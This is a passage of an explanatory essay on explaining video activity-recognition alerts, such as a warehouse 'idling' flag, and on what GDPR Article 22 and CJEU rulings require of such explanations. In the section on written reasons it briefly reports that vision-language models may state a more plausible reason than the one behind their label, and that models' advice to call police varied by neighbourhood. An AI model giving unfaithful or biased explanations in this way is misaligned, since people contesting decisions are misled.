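Two explanation methods can give different accounts of the same clip even when both do better than chance. Shapley values for the action "pick up" can look sensible. In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024), the hands and head had the highest values while the person was reaching, and the other joints stayed near zero. *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) applied both Shapley values and Grad-CAM to a model that recognised the same action. At the same moment of the clip, Shapley values gave most weight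 to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM gave most weight to the left arm and leg. Disturbing the joints that each method ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy more than disturbing random joints, so by that standard both explanations were faithful to some degree. An employer or police force free to choose between them could present whichever looked better.

Grad-CAM was also faster. For one class of actions, it took about four minutes, while a single round of Shapley values took 3.22 hours. Shapley values of this kind are therefore too slow for an officer with a live alert, but the delay would hardly matter for a complaint weeks later, as long as somebody had kept the recording.

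### Examples and named concepts

Prototypes are the easiest built-in explanations to understand. Kundu and colleagues describe DeXAR, a system for home sensors. It compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, learns a few typical examples of each activity, and labels a new recording by its similarity to those examples. The matching example serves as the explanation. The picker might see a clip of a man leaning on a trolley and looking at his phone, and could point out that she was not doing that. But the model compares lists of numbers, so it may rate two clips as similar for reasons that nobody can see by watching them.

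A concept bottleneck model first turns the recording into values for a short list of named observations, then calculates the label from those values alone. The list therefore accounts completely for the second part of the calculation. In X-CHAR, another of the systems that Kundu and colleagues review, the observations are steps such as opening a fridge or pouring water, and the model infers the larger activity from their sequence.

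Suppose the picker's employer uses a model with three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1:

> score = −1 + 3 × (still) + 2 × (hands empty) − 2.5 × (facing shelf)

The system turns the score into a probability of idling with a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and sends an alert when the probability passes 0.8. The table shows what the software calculated for the picker and what it would have calculated with one value corrected.

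| Concept | Weight | Value | Adds | Corrected value | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | −1.0 | – | −1.0 |
| Still | 3 | 0.9 | +2.7 | 0.9 | +2.7 |
| Hands empty | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Facing shelf | −2.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.3** | | **0.9** |
| **Probability** | | | **0.91** | | **0.71** |

The picker reads that her hands were empty, but she remembers holding a scanner that was black like her gloves. If the "hands empty" score should have been 0.1, the probability falls to 0.71 and the system sends no alert. A heat map would probably have coloured her arms, and she would not have found the mistake.

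She can also work out how wrong the software had to be. With the other values unchanged, any figure below about 0.34 for "hands empty" would have kept the probability under 0.8. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change that would have led to a different result.

The worker can also challenge the weights. The −2.5 means the model treats facing a shelf as a sign that a worker is busy. If she had been just as still and empty-handed but squarely facing a shelf, the probability would have been 0.69 and the system would not have alerted her supervisor. She could reasonably ask why waiting at a conveyor counts against her when waiting at a shelf doesn't.

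Suppose she had put the scanner down and all three original values were right. Every line of the explanation would then be accurate, but the alert would still be unjust, because the model has no concept for a jammed conveyor. A developer who had foreseen jams could have added "belt stopped" with a weight of −3, which would have lowered the probability from 0.91 to 0.33. But someone has to think of the concept and collect examples of it, and warehouse workers have many other good reasons to stand still.

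The account also does not explain the values themselves. The part of the model that produced 0.8 for "hands empty" is an ordinary opaque network. To find out why it gave that value, the picker would need a heat map or something similar, which would bring its own uncertainty.

### Concepts made of movement

Relying on named concepts is itself a limitation, because many movements don't have a name. TraCE, which Lee and colleagues presented in November 2026, builds concepts directly from movement. Software follows points on people and objects across 16 frames at a time, keeps only the strongest movements and groups similar paths. Each group becomes a concept. For a dataset of interactions between two people, this produced 121 concepts. A language model that can process video adds ordinary named concepts for objects and scenes. Like the picker's model, TraCE then estimates a value for each concept,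 multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

TraCE shows a lay person the three concepts that contributed most to the label, drawn as lines of movement over the video. The sum of the concepts' contributions is built into the model, but the picture is partly post hoc, because TraCE uses Grad-CAM to decide where on the frame to draw the lines.

This kind of explanation suits the Mannheim hugs well. The dataset of two people interacting includes both pushing and hugging. For one clip of pushing, the top concepts showed one person's push and the other person's movement away, both of which an officer would look for. TraCE labelled 97.4% of the clips in that dataset correctly, compared with 99.7% for the opaque model it started from. Across four datasets, the averages were 90.8% and 91.8%, so the explanation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But the two-person dataset has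 only five kinds of interaction, all filmed indoors, and no crowds.

Concepts allow a more precise test of faithfulness than deletion, because the tester can switch off one idea and leave the video intact. Lee and colleagues tried this on clips where the direction of movement decides the label, such as pushing something left or right. The model labelled 81.1% of them correctly. When they switched off the concepts for the true direction, accuracy fell by 24.2 points. When they instead switched off the same number of concepts for the opposite direction, or others chosen at random, accuracy rose by about one point. The model evidently used the concepts as the explanation implied. On more general clips from YouTube, the difference in accuracy between switching off important concepts and switching off random ones was smaller.

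Switching off a concept can also correct individual mistakes. In one clip, somebody pushed an object from right to left, but the model labelled the action "opening bottle". The explanation showed a large contribution from the concept "bottle cap". With that concept switched off, the model gave the right label. An investigator could run the same test on a disputed alert, and the result would be easy for a complainant to follow.

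The concepts can still be wrong. In the clips about direction, the strongest concept matched the true direction 67.5% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was wrong in about a third of the clips. Since the model labelled more than 80% correctly, some correct labels probably came with a misleading strongest concept. In the researchers' surveys, people strongly preferred TraCE to explanations based on poses or on verbal descriptions of movement. The surveys asked which explanation better helped people understand the answer, but did not test whether they would notice a wrong explanation.

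TraCE would also be a poor fit for the picker's case. It learns its distinctive concepts from strong movements, and she was accused of hardly moving, so a label of idling would have to rest mainly on the objects and scene around her.

### Written reasons

A vision-language model can explain its label in words. For the picker, the explanation might be "The worker is standing beside the conveyor with empty hands and does not appear to be working." Anyone can understand this, and the model isn't tied to a fixed list of concepts. Unlike the other methods, it can include details no developer anticipated. If no developer thought about jams, for example, the explanation may still mention the stopped belt if it is visible.

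The weakness of a written explanation is that nothing ties its words to the label. Readers can't check it by adding up contributions to the score, as they can with the concept model. If a second model writes the sentence about a label that the first model gave, the explanation is clearly post hoc. If a single model produces both, the explanation counts as built in because the same parts generate the label and the sentence, but the model could still produce the label "idling" on one basis and state another that sounds better. Kundu and colleagues make a similar point about model-generated explanations, and consider it difficult to verify that they are faithful.

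The usual tests only partly apply to written explanations. *Unifying VXAI* lists these among the kinds of explanation that could be tested by giving a model random weights. This would reveal little about a single model that both labels and explains, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish however good its reasons normally are. The test is more useful when one model gives the label and another explains it. The tester randomizes the first model's weights and leaves the second model unchanged. If the second still produces equally persuasive reasons for labels that are now random, its reasons describe the video, and their connection to the label is made up.

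Deletion can also check which parts of a picture a model relied on for its answer. *Saliency-R1* (2026) computed heat maps for a small vision-language model's answers about photographs, then removed the highlighted parts and measured how much this lowered the model's probability of giving the same answer. With 5% of the picture removed, the new maps scored about 5% better than those of the best rival method. A map like this could show that a sentence about the picker's hands was based on another part of the picture, but not whether the reason given in the sentence was the real one.

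To check whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a label, a tester has to edit the clip and run it through the model again. The tester can change something the explanation mentions. For example, if it cites empty hands, the tester edits a box into them. If the label and its score stay the same, the empty hands were not the reason. The tester can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the background or the clothes. If the label changes, the explanation omitted something that mattered.

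An experiment with home security footage by Jain, Calacci and Wilson gives reason to doubt the explanations that models write for their own output. The models' advice to call the police often didn't follow from what they had identified in the video, and with some models it varied with the neighbourhood. If a model's written reason had mentioned only the person at the door, a reader would have needed to compare its advice across many videos to discover that the neighbourhood mattered too.

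Lee and colleagues offer an alternative for questions in ordinary language. Their system answers multiple-choice questions about a video by matching the concepts it finds there with the concepts each answer would need. It lists these concepts with its answer, so a tester can remove some and measure the effect. On a set of questions about everyday situations, removing the 5% of movement concepts that contributed most cut accuracy by 40.5 points, while removing a random 5% cut it by 1.3. On a second set, which tests the understanding of time, the cuts were 11.9 and 4.3 points. This is much better evidence of why the system chose an answer than a fluent sentence would be, but the system can only choose between answers written in advance.

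All these tests require the model, the original recording and the settings used that day. The employer or the supplier may have them, but the picker has only a letter and, at best, a copy of the explanation.

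## When does the GDPR treat an activity label as an automated decision?

What the picker can demand from her employer under the GDPR depends partly on whether software alone decided to warn her. If it did, Article 22 may prohibit the warning, and an employer who relies on one of the article's three exceptions must let her put her case to a human being. Extra duties to explain the decision also apply. If a supervisor made up his own mind, Article 22 gives her no rights, even if he was wrong. The Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the runner's stop, contains a similar prohibition in Article 11.

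### A decision, by software alone, with serious effects

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree.

The GDPR does not define a decision, and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. The closest official guidance for activity alerts is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a letter in which the Dutch data protection authority advised the government on software that selects tax returns for a manual check. The authority regards any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision,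 including selection for a check. An idling alert is similar, since the software picks out one worker for somebody to look at.

The authority also takes the view that software profiles everyone it assesses, not only the people it flags. If it marks 1% of applications as risky, it has placed the other 99% in a low-risk group. By that reasoning, the warehouse camera evaluates every picker on the shift, including those it labels as working. Whether this is lawful under Article 22 depends on what happens to the pickers as a result.

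Most alerts will probably fail the third condition because they have no legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as a fine or a dismissal, and it always counts. Other effects count only if they are significant, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says must be judged case by case. It considers a light, foreseeable check normally not significant, even if it takes the person time and effort. An unannounced home visit made only because software selected the address can be significant, as can effects that last, recur or spread to other settings. The test is whether this type of decision can affect people significantly, so an employer can't avoid it by showing that one worker was not significantly affected.

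Article 22 therefore probably doesn't cover a supervisor walking over to the conveyor to ask what is going on. It could if false alerts brought him back every few hours, all year. The written warning is more serious from the start, because in many countries it is a step towards dismissal. The Dutch authority accepts that raising someone's chance of serious consequences can itself be a significant effect.

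Storing an alert can matter as much as disciplining someone over it. The authority warns that automatically keeping or sharing a risk flag before anyone has reviewed it will quickly amount to a significant effect. If the system adds the picker's eleven minutes to a productivity record that determines who gets the better shifts, the alert may cost her money every month, even if no supervisor has looked at it or given her a warning.

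### Three exceptions, and what comes with them

A controller may leave a significant decision to software only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

None of these exceptions suits the picker's employer well. He could argue that automated warnings are necessary to perform the employment contract, but that is hard to defend if a supervisor could walk to the conveyor and check. Consent is doubtful because an employee who fears for her job can hardly refuse. A national law could authorise the practice, but it would have to contain its own safeguards. Dutch law gave public bodies a general exemption for some automated decisions and left them to devise the safeguards themselves. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised that this conflicts with EU law, because the safeguards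 are supposed to bind those bodies.

Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the same rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could affect activity recognition more than credit scoring, because a label such as "fallen" or a long record of how slowly someone bends may reveal an illness.

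The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it. If the employer lets software issue the warning and no exception applies, he breaks the law even if the picker never complains and even if the software correctly detected that she took an unauthorised break.

### Can the alert itself be the decision?

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the score to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered false. It told her the score and the general method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

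If the court had accepted that argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. The bank generally didn't know, and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as having made a decision. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the calculation of the score as a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

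An activity label differs from a credit score in two ways. First, it describes what someone is doing now, while a credit score predicts what they will do. This probably doesn't matter, because the GDPR's definition of profiling covers analysing a person's behaviour or performance at work as well as predicting it. Second, SCHUFA and the bank were separate controllers, whereas the picker's employer typically both runs the cameras and issues the warnings. A supplier that merely operates the software on the employer's instructions is not a controller. The gap in protection that worried the court is therefore smaller, because responsibility isn't split between two companies. But the court's objection to treating a decisive score as mere preparation applies equally within one company.

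The main issue is therefore how strongly people rely on the alerts. The officers at the Cannes film festival never went to the scene because of an alarm, so they were clearly not drawing strongly on the software. A warehouse that gave written warnings for nearly every idling alert would be drawing strongly on it.

Still, the share of alerts that people follow is an imperfect test of whether they review them. Suppose the software were right about 98 of every 100 alerts. A careful supervisor would confirm 98 and one who never looked would confirm all 100, so a court could hardly tell them apart by the numbers. It would have to ask what each supervisor did with an alert before acting on it. A low rate of confirmation is better evidence, because it shows that somebody sometimes disagrees with the software.

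Most later cases have also concerned credit. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in a trade publication on marketing and data protection, lists a 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit indicators and an August 2026 Berlin court decision against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. The other main line of cases concerns work and is closer to the picker's situation.

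### What the Amsterdam court accepted as human review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Most of these are routine, and a single ride assignment has little effect on a driver. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes from the rulings that repetition mattered, because one decision after another affected how much a driver earned. This supports the view that a stream of small productivity judgments can add up to a significant effect.

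The deactivation case shows most clearly what human review has to involve. Uber had told four drivers that it was closing their accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees of a risk team then took the final decision. It said internal protocols required them to analyse other facts besides the software's findings.

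The court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases by automated means alone, even though on paper this procedure is better than many warehouses are likely to have. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to comment. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the team worked from Kraków, and Uber failed to show that its involvement was much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

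The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. The court treated the interview as evidence, so the ruling doesn't mean that the law always requires one. But an interview will usually give the interviewer information that the software didn't have.

Reasonable judges can differ about how much proof a company must produce. In 2021 a lower court found enough human intervention, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. After the appeal, Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review (TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant ‘meaningful human review’ exists following fresh calls*). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling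 in the drivers' favour and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has tried to turn such rulings into practical requirements. Its 2024 letter describes human intervention as a step between the automated decision and its consequences. The reviewer must understand how the software works and how it shapes the outcome, and must check whether the general assumption behind the selection holds in the individual case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, guidance from July 2025 adds that reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An earlier draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software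 and to use that authority when warranted (PPC Land).

The 2024 letter goes much further in one passage, where the authority thinks that a public body may not use a selection rule at all if nobody can properly test its criteria, "such as the weights in a neural network", because a person might be unable to defend herself in court. Activity recognition largely uses neural networks, so the passage, taken literally, would bar public bodies from using most of the software described so far to select people, and it would favour models with built-in explanations. But the letter is advice about tax and benefits, and no court has to follow it. It is also unclear whether the authority would accept a model that a complainant can test from the outside, by changing the clip and running it again.

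### The €824.99 million fine

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Its investigation began after the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives examples of what led to suspicion, including unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and to permanent deactivation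 if they persisted.

The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, which significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through the platform. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since ended the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

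Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it made none permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. It also pointed out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That small number is a good argument for a smaller fine but a weak one against a breach, since Article 22 protects each person individually. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and it comes to about 1.85% of that turnover, below the legal maximum of 4% (PPC Land).

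Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40% of the value of all GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or was still being contested by companies. The finding that even temporary suspensions were unlawful is therefore the authority's view for now, and a court may take a narrower one.

Neither the fine nor the Amsterdam rulings concern video. The finding about loss of income still applies easily, because it makes no difference to a worker whether a detour or a posture led the software to block her next shift. The fine is less helpful on how much review is enough, since the authority found none. The Amsterdam rulings are more useful on that question, but Uber's employees were reviewing patterns in trip data, which are hard to judge by eye. A supervisor with a clip can see what happened,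 so a court may find his review more convincing, even if the clip doesn't show why the picker stood still.

### The picker, twice

In the first version, the supervisor forwards the alert to the personnel department, which sends its standard warning letter. Two people have handled the alert, but neither has formed a view about whether the picker was working. Their involvement is very close to what the Amsterdam court called symbolic. The warning is therefore probably a solely automated decision. No exception obviously covers it, so the employer has probably broken Article 22 by sending it. If an exception did apply, the picker would be entitled to give her account of the conveyor to someone with the power to withdraw the warning.

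In the second version, the supervisor watches all eleven minutes of the clip. He has the authority to dismiss alerts and sometimes does. He sees a woman standing beside a conveyor with a scanner in her hand, decides she was idle and signs the warning. He doesn't ask her about it or look at the repair log.

The employer can reasonably argue that Article 22 no longer applies. A person with the power to decide looked at the evidence and reached a mistaken conclusion that he could have reached without any software. Article 22 was not written to correct human misjudgments of this kind.

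The picker's best reply is that the supervisor checked the wrong thing. He confirmed that she was standing still, which nobody disputed, but accepted the software's assumption that a picker who stands still isn't working, without asking whether it was true that day. The Dutch authority expects a reviewer to test this assumption, and the Amsterdam court looked for signs that somebody had spoken to the drivers. Still, the supervisor did more than Uber could prove its staff had done, and a court might well find that enough. The outcome would probably depend on details such as whether the stopped belt was visible in the clip, what he had read on the screen before he pressed play, and how often he had rejected earlier alerts.

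If he had spent two minutes asking her, the employer would have been in a much stronger legal position, and the picker would probably never have received the warning. But those two minutes cost money. In the earlier example, the software mislabels 0.5% of working minutes, so a supervisor of 40 pickers would receive about 96 false alerts per eight-hour shift. Spending two minutes on each would take more than three hours. An employer who bought the software to reduce supervision has a strong incentive to cut the review to almost nothing.

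She may not know which version happened, because the letter looks the same in both. In the Amsterdam case Uber lost because it could not substantiate the human part of the process, so the picker doesn't necessarily have to prove that nobody looked. The employer has to show what the supervisor did, and a log that records only a click on "confirm" would not help much. But she first has to know that software was involved, and then dispute the warning.

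Even if Article 22 does not apply, all processing of personal data must meet the general principles in Article 5, including accuracy, and must have one of the legal grounds in Article 6, as the CJEU has stressed. The picker could therefore challenge the accuracy of a record that says she was idle when she was waiting for a repair, whether a person or a system wrote it.

### Proposed changes in the EU, and a different rule in Britain

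In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to PPC Land, the proposal would replace the individual's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The fact that a human could make the decision would not prevent a controller from deciding by automated means alone.

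For the picker, this second change matters more than the first. The first would change little, because the CJEU already reads the present article as a prohibition with exceptions, which is much the same as a list of permitted cases. The second would considerably weaken her best argument against the contract exception, which is that a supervisor could have checked in person and made the decision without software. The employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and a warning for waiting beside a broken machine hardly is. The present text applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a new one.

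Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The UK GDPR is the version of the regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A British employer may now generally let software make significant decisions on the usual legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. A restriction similar to the old one still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data.

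In return, the employer must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

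A picker in Leeds who received the forwarded warning could therefore not argue that software should never have decided her case, unless sensitive data played a part. She could insist that a person review the decision, and she would have a right to be told that software had made it. A picker in Lille could argue that the warning was unlawful from the day it was sent, but this stronger rule might help her less in practice if she never learns that there was an alert.

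## What must an explanation under the GDPR contain?

If the picker's warning was a solely automated decision, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 13, her employer must give her this information without being asked when he collects data from her. Article 14 sets the same duty for data he gets in other ways, including data he generates himself, such as a label. Article 15 lets her ask for the information later, for instance when she receives the warning. He must also tell her what the processing means for her and what consequences to expect. Article 12 requires him to explain all this concisely and in plain language.

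None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, under which a person facing an automated decision should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves, so scholars disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

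Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. The European Parliament had wanted to put such a right into the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 also apply before any decision has been made, so a controller can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they read it the same way. On this reading, a warehouse picker would learn that the software judges posture and movement, but not why it labelled her idle.

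Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can understand it and use it to exercise her rights. These include the right to contest the decision, which she can hardly do if she knows only how the system treats people in general. They also doubted that general and individual explanations are separate, because if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a full enough explanation of the model, together with her data, also explains her result.

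The drafting history gave more support to Wachter and her co-authors, but Selbst and Powles better explained what the information is for. EU courts interpret legislation by its purpose as well as its wording, which favoured Selbst and Powles's view.

### The €10 phone contract

The case that settled much of the dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the agency disclosed a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

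An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had done its duty. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

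In February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for her. The judges reasoned that people cannot put their case or contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it. The controller must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from this duty.

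But the court did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula by itself is not concise and intelligible enough to be an adequate answer, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The judges suggested the simpler approach of telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The Vienna court had worried that a short, plain explanation is easy to understand but hard to check, and that a controller could get it wrong, as Dun & Bradstreet apparently had. The CJEU dealt with this only in part. CK could use her general right of access to obtain the data and the profile the phone company had actually received. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why that profile differed from the one it had shown her, but CK did not get a right to recalculate the score.

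The suggestion about changed data also lets the controller choose which change to report. In the invented concept model described earlier, the picker would not have been flagged if the software had found something in her hands, or if her value for "still" had been below about 0.6 instead of 0.9. Her employer could truthfully write only that she would not have been flagged if she had moved about more, and she would learn nothing she could use. The employer should have to give her several such changes, including any that depend on something the software may have misread.

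### When the method is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more because its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally ruled out access in such cases. The CJEU held that national law may not decide such cases in advance. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

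In the picker's case, the secret would usually belong to the software's supplier. Her employer could not refuse to explain just because the supplier won't tell him, but he might persuade the authority that she should not see the exact weights. She would then depend on an official to examine them properly.

In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court rejected a credit agency's claim of secrecy in a case about another credit report. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency did not say which information was secret and did not submit the material despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper answer. The agency had earlier maintained that it had no specific score for the complainant, and the scores came to light only during the proceedings.

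### How courts have applied the ruling

In a March 2025 circular to credit agencies, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote that a general description of the method would probably not suffice, that their answers must address the individual case, and that it could fine agencies that fell short. A later decision, published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), concerned an energy supply contract. In it, the authority ordered a company to disclose which data went into a score, the statistical principles behind it and the importance of each input.

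German courts have mostly moved the same way. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth required an account of which inputs affected a credit score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The administrative court in Wiesbaden went into more detail late that year, when it decided the SCHUFA case it had earlier referred to the CJEU. The woman in that case had no negative payment history but had received a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a high risk. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the agency must name the data it actually used, rank them by influence and say how changes would alter the score, but may keep its formula secret. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), from the regional chamber of commerce, also stresses that the court required an individual account rather than abstract information.

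In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket trade secret defence and held that the company must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The court sent four cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, which must decide how much SCHUFA has to disclose.

For a flagged worker, the more important cases may be those that require an automated decision before a person has a right to an explanation of the logic. In April 2025 a regional court in Munich, LG München II (2025), rejected a request for such an explanation because there had been no automated decision under Article 22. It also accepted trade secrecy as a reason to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the later ruling on SCHUFA, but its first reason has held up better. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative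 court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided that the right requires a concrete automated decision about the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the lower court had thought it enough that the score might have influenced a decision. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that there was such a decision or how it affected him.

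The wording of Article 15 might have supported a broader view, because it requires the information "at least in those cases" in which Article 22 applies. If other courts follow the Austrian one, the picker will have to show that software decided her case before she can find out how it did so. If her supervisor watched the clip and made up his own mind, she may have no right to an explanation of the software's logic.

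### What lawyers thought of the existing methods

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the CJEU ruled, tested whether standard explanation methods would satisfy lawyers. The study collected nine questionnaires from legal academics and practitioners who work on AI, and interviewed six legal professionals. In the questionnaire, participants played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that had to explain a software credit assessment to an ordinary customer. The software refused credit unless the risk score was below 0.5.

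The experts saw the output of three methods. SHAP computed Shapley values for items of data about the customer. DiCE listed several hypothetical customers whose data differed slightly from the real customer's and who would have received a different result. LORE gave one rule that accounted for the decision and another that would have reversed it. DiCE and LORE both use counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, introduced to the field with Chris Russell in 2018. The CJEU recommended this kind of explanation soon after the study.

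The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. Their opinions on legality were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged legality largely by whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, which is close to the test the CJEU adopted.

Nine people are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and no bank customers took part. The study also assumed that the bank would voluntarily give truthful explanations, whereas an employer defending a warning has reasons to choose the least helpful explanation. Still, the participants were specialists looking at a few familiar facts about a borrower, so a warehouse worker is unlikely to cope better with an explanation that uses coloured joints.

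### Would the software's own explanations be enough?

The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement for explanations of activity recognition. If a heat map barely changes when someone scrambles the model's weights, an employer who sends it to the picker has not described the procedure his software applied. The rulings so far mostly concern credit scores, so it is unclear how strictly judges will apply this requirement to neural networks.

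Even a faithful heat map would probably be an inadequate explanation, because the picker could not tell from the colour over her arms which different finding would have prevented the alert.

A list of concepts fits the ruling much better. It shows the observations ranked by influence and makes it easy to calculate what would have changed the result, which is almost exactly what the Wiesbaden court demanded. The employer would still have to put the list into plain language, because a table of weights with a formula is close to what the CJEU found inadequate. The employer might not have to explain why the network gave "hands empty" a value of 0.8, since the picker can dispute that finding without knowing how the network reached it.

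A written reason from a language model would be the most readable of these outputs and the riskiest. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" explanation was readable but did not match the result. Someone should test a generated reason on an edited clip before an employer relies on it.

The clip alone would not meet the duty to explain the logic, because it shows the software's input but not how the software interpreted it.

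### An answer for the picker

In the version where the supervisor forwarded the alert unread, the picker should receive the following answer if she asks for an explanation. The concept model could supply the part in italics, but only the employer knows the rest.

> *Software analysed video of you from 10:14 to 10:25 on 3 March and labelled you as not working, mostly because you were standing still and partly because your hands looked empty. If it had detected something in your hands, it would not have sent an alert.* Your supervisor forwarded the alert without watching the video, and we sent the warning because of the alert. Nobody checked whether the conveyor was running. The warning stays on your file for a year, and a second one could lead to dismissal. We enclose the video. If you disagree, you can write to Ms Novak in personnel, who can withdraw the warning.

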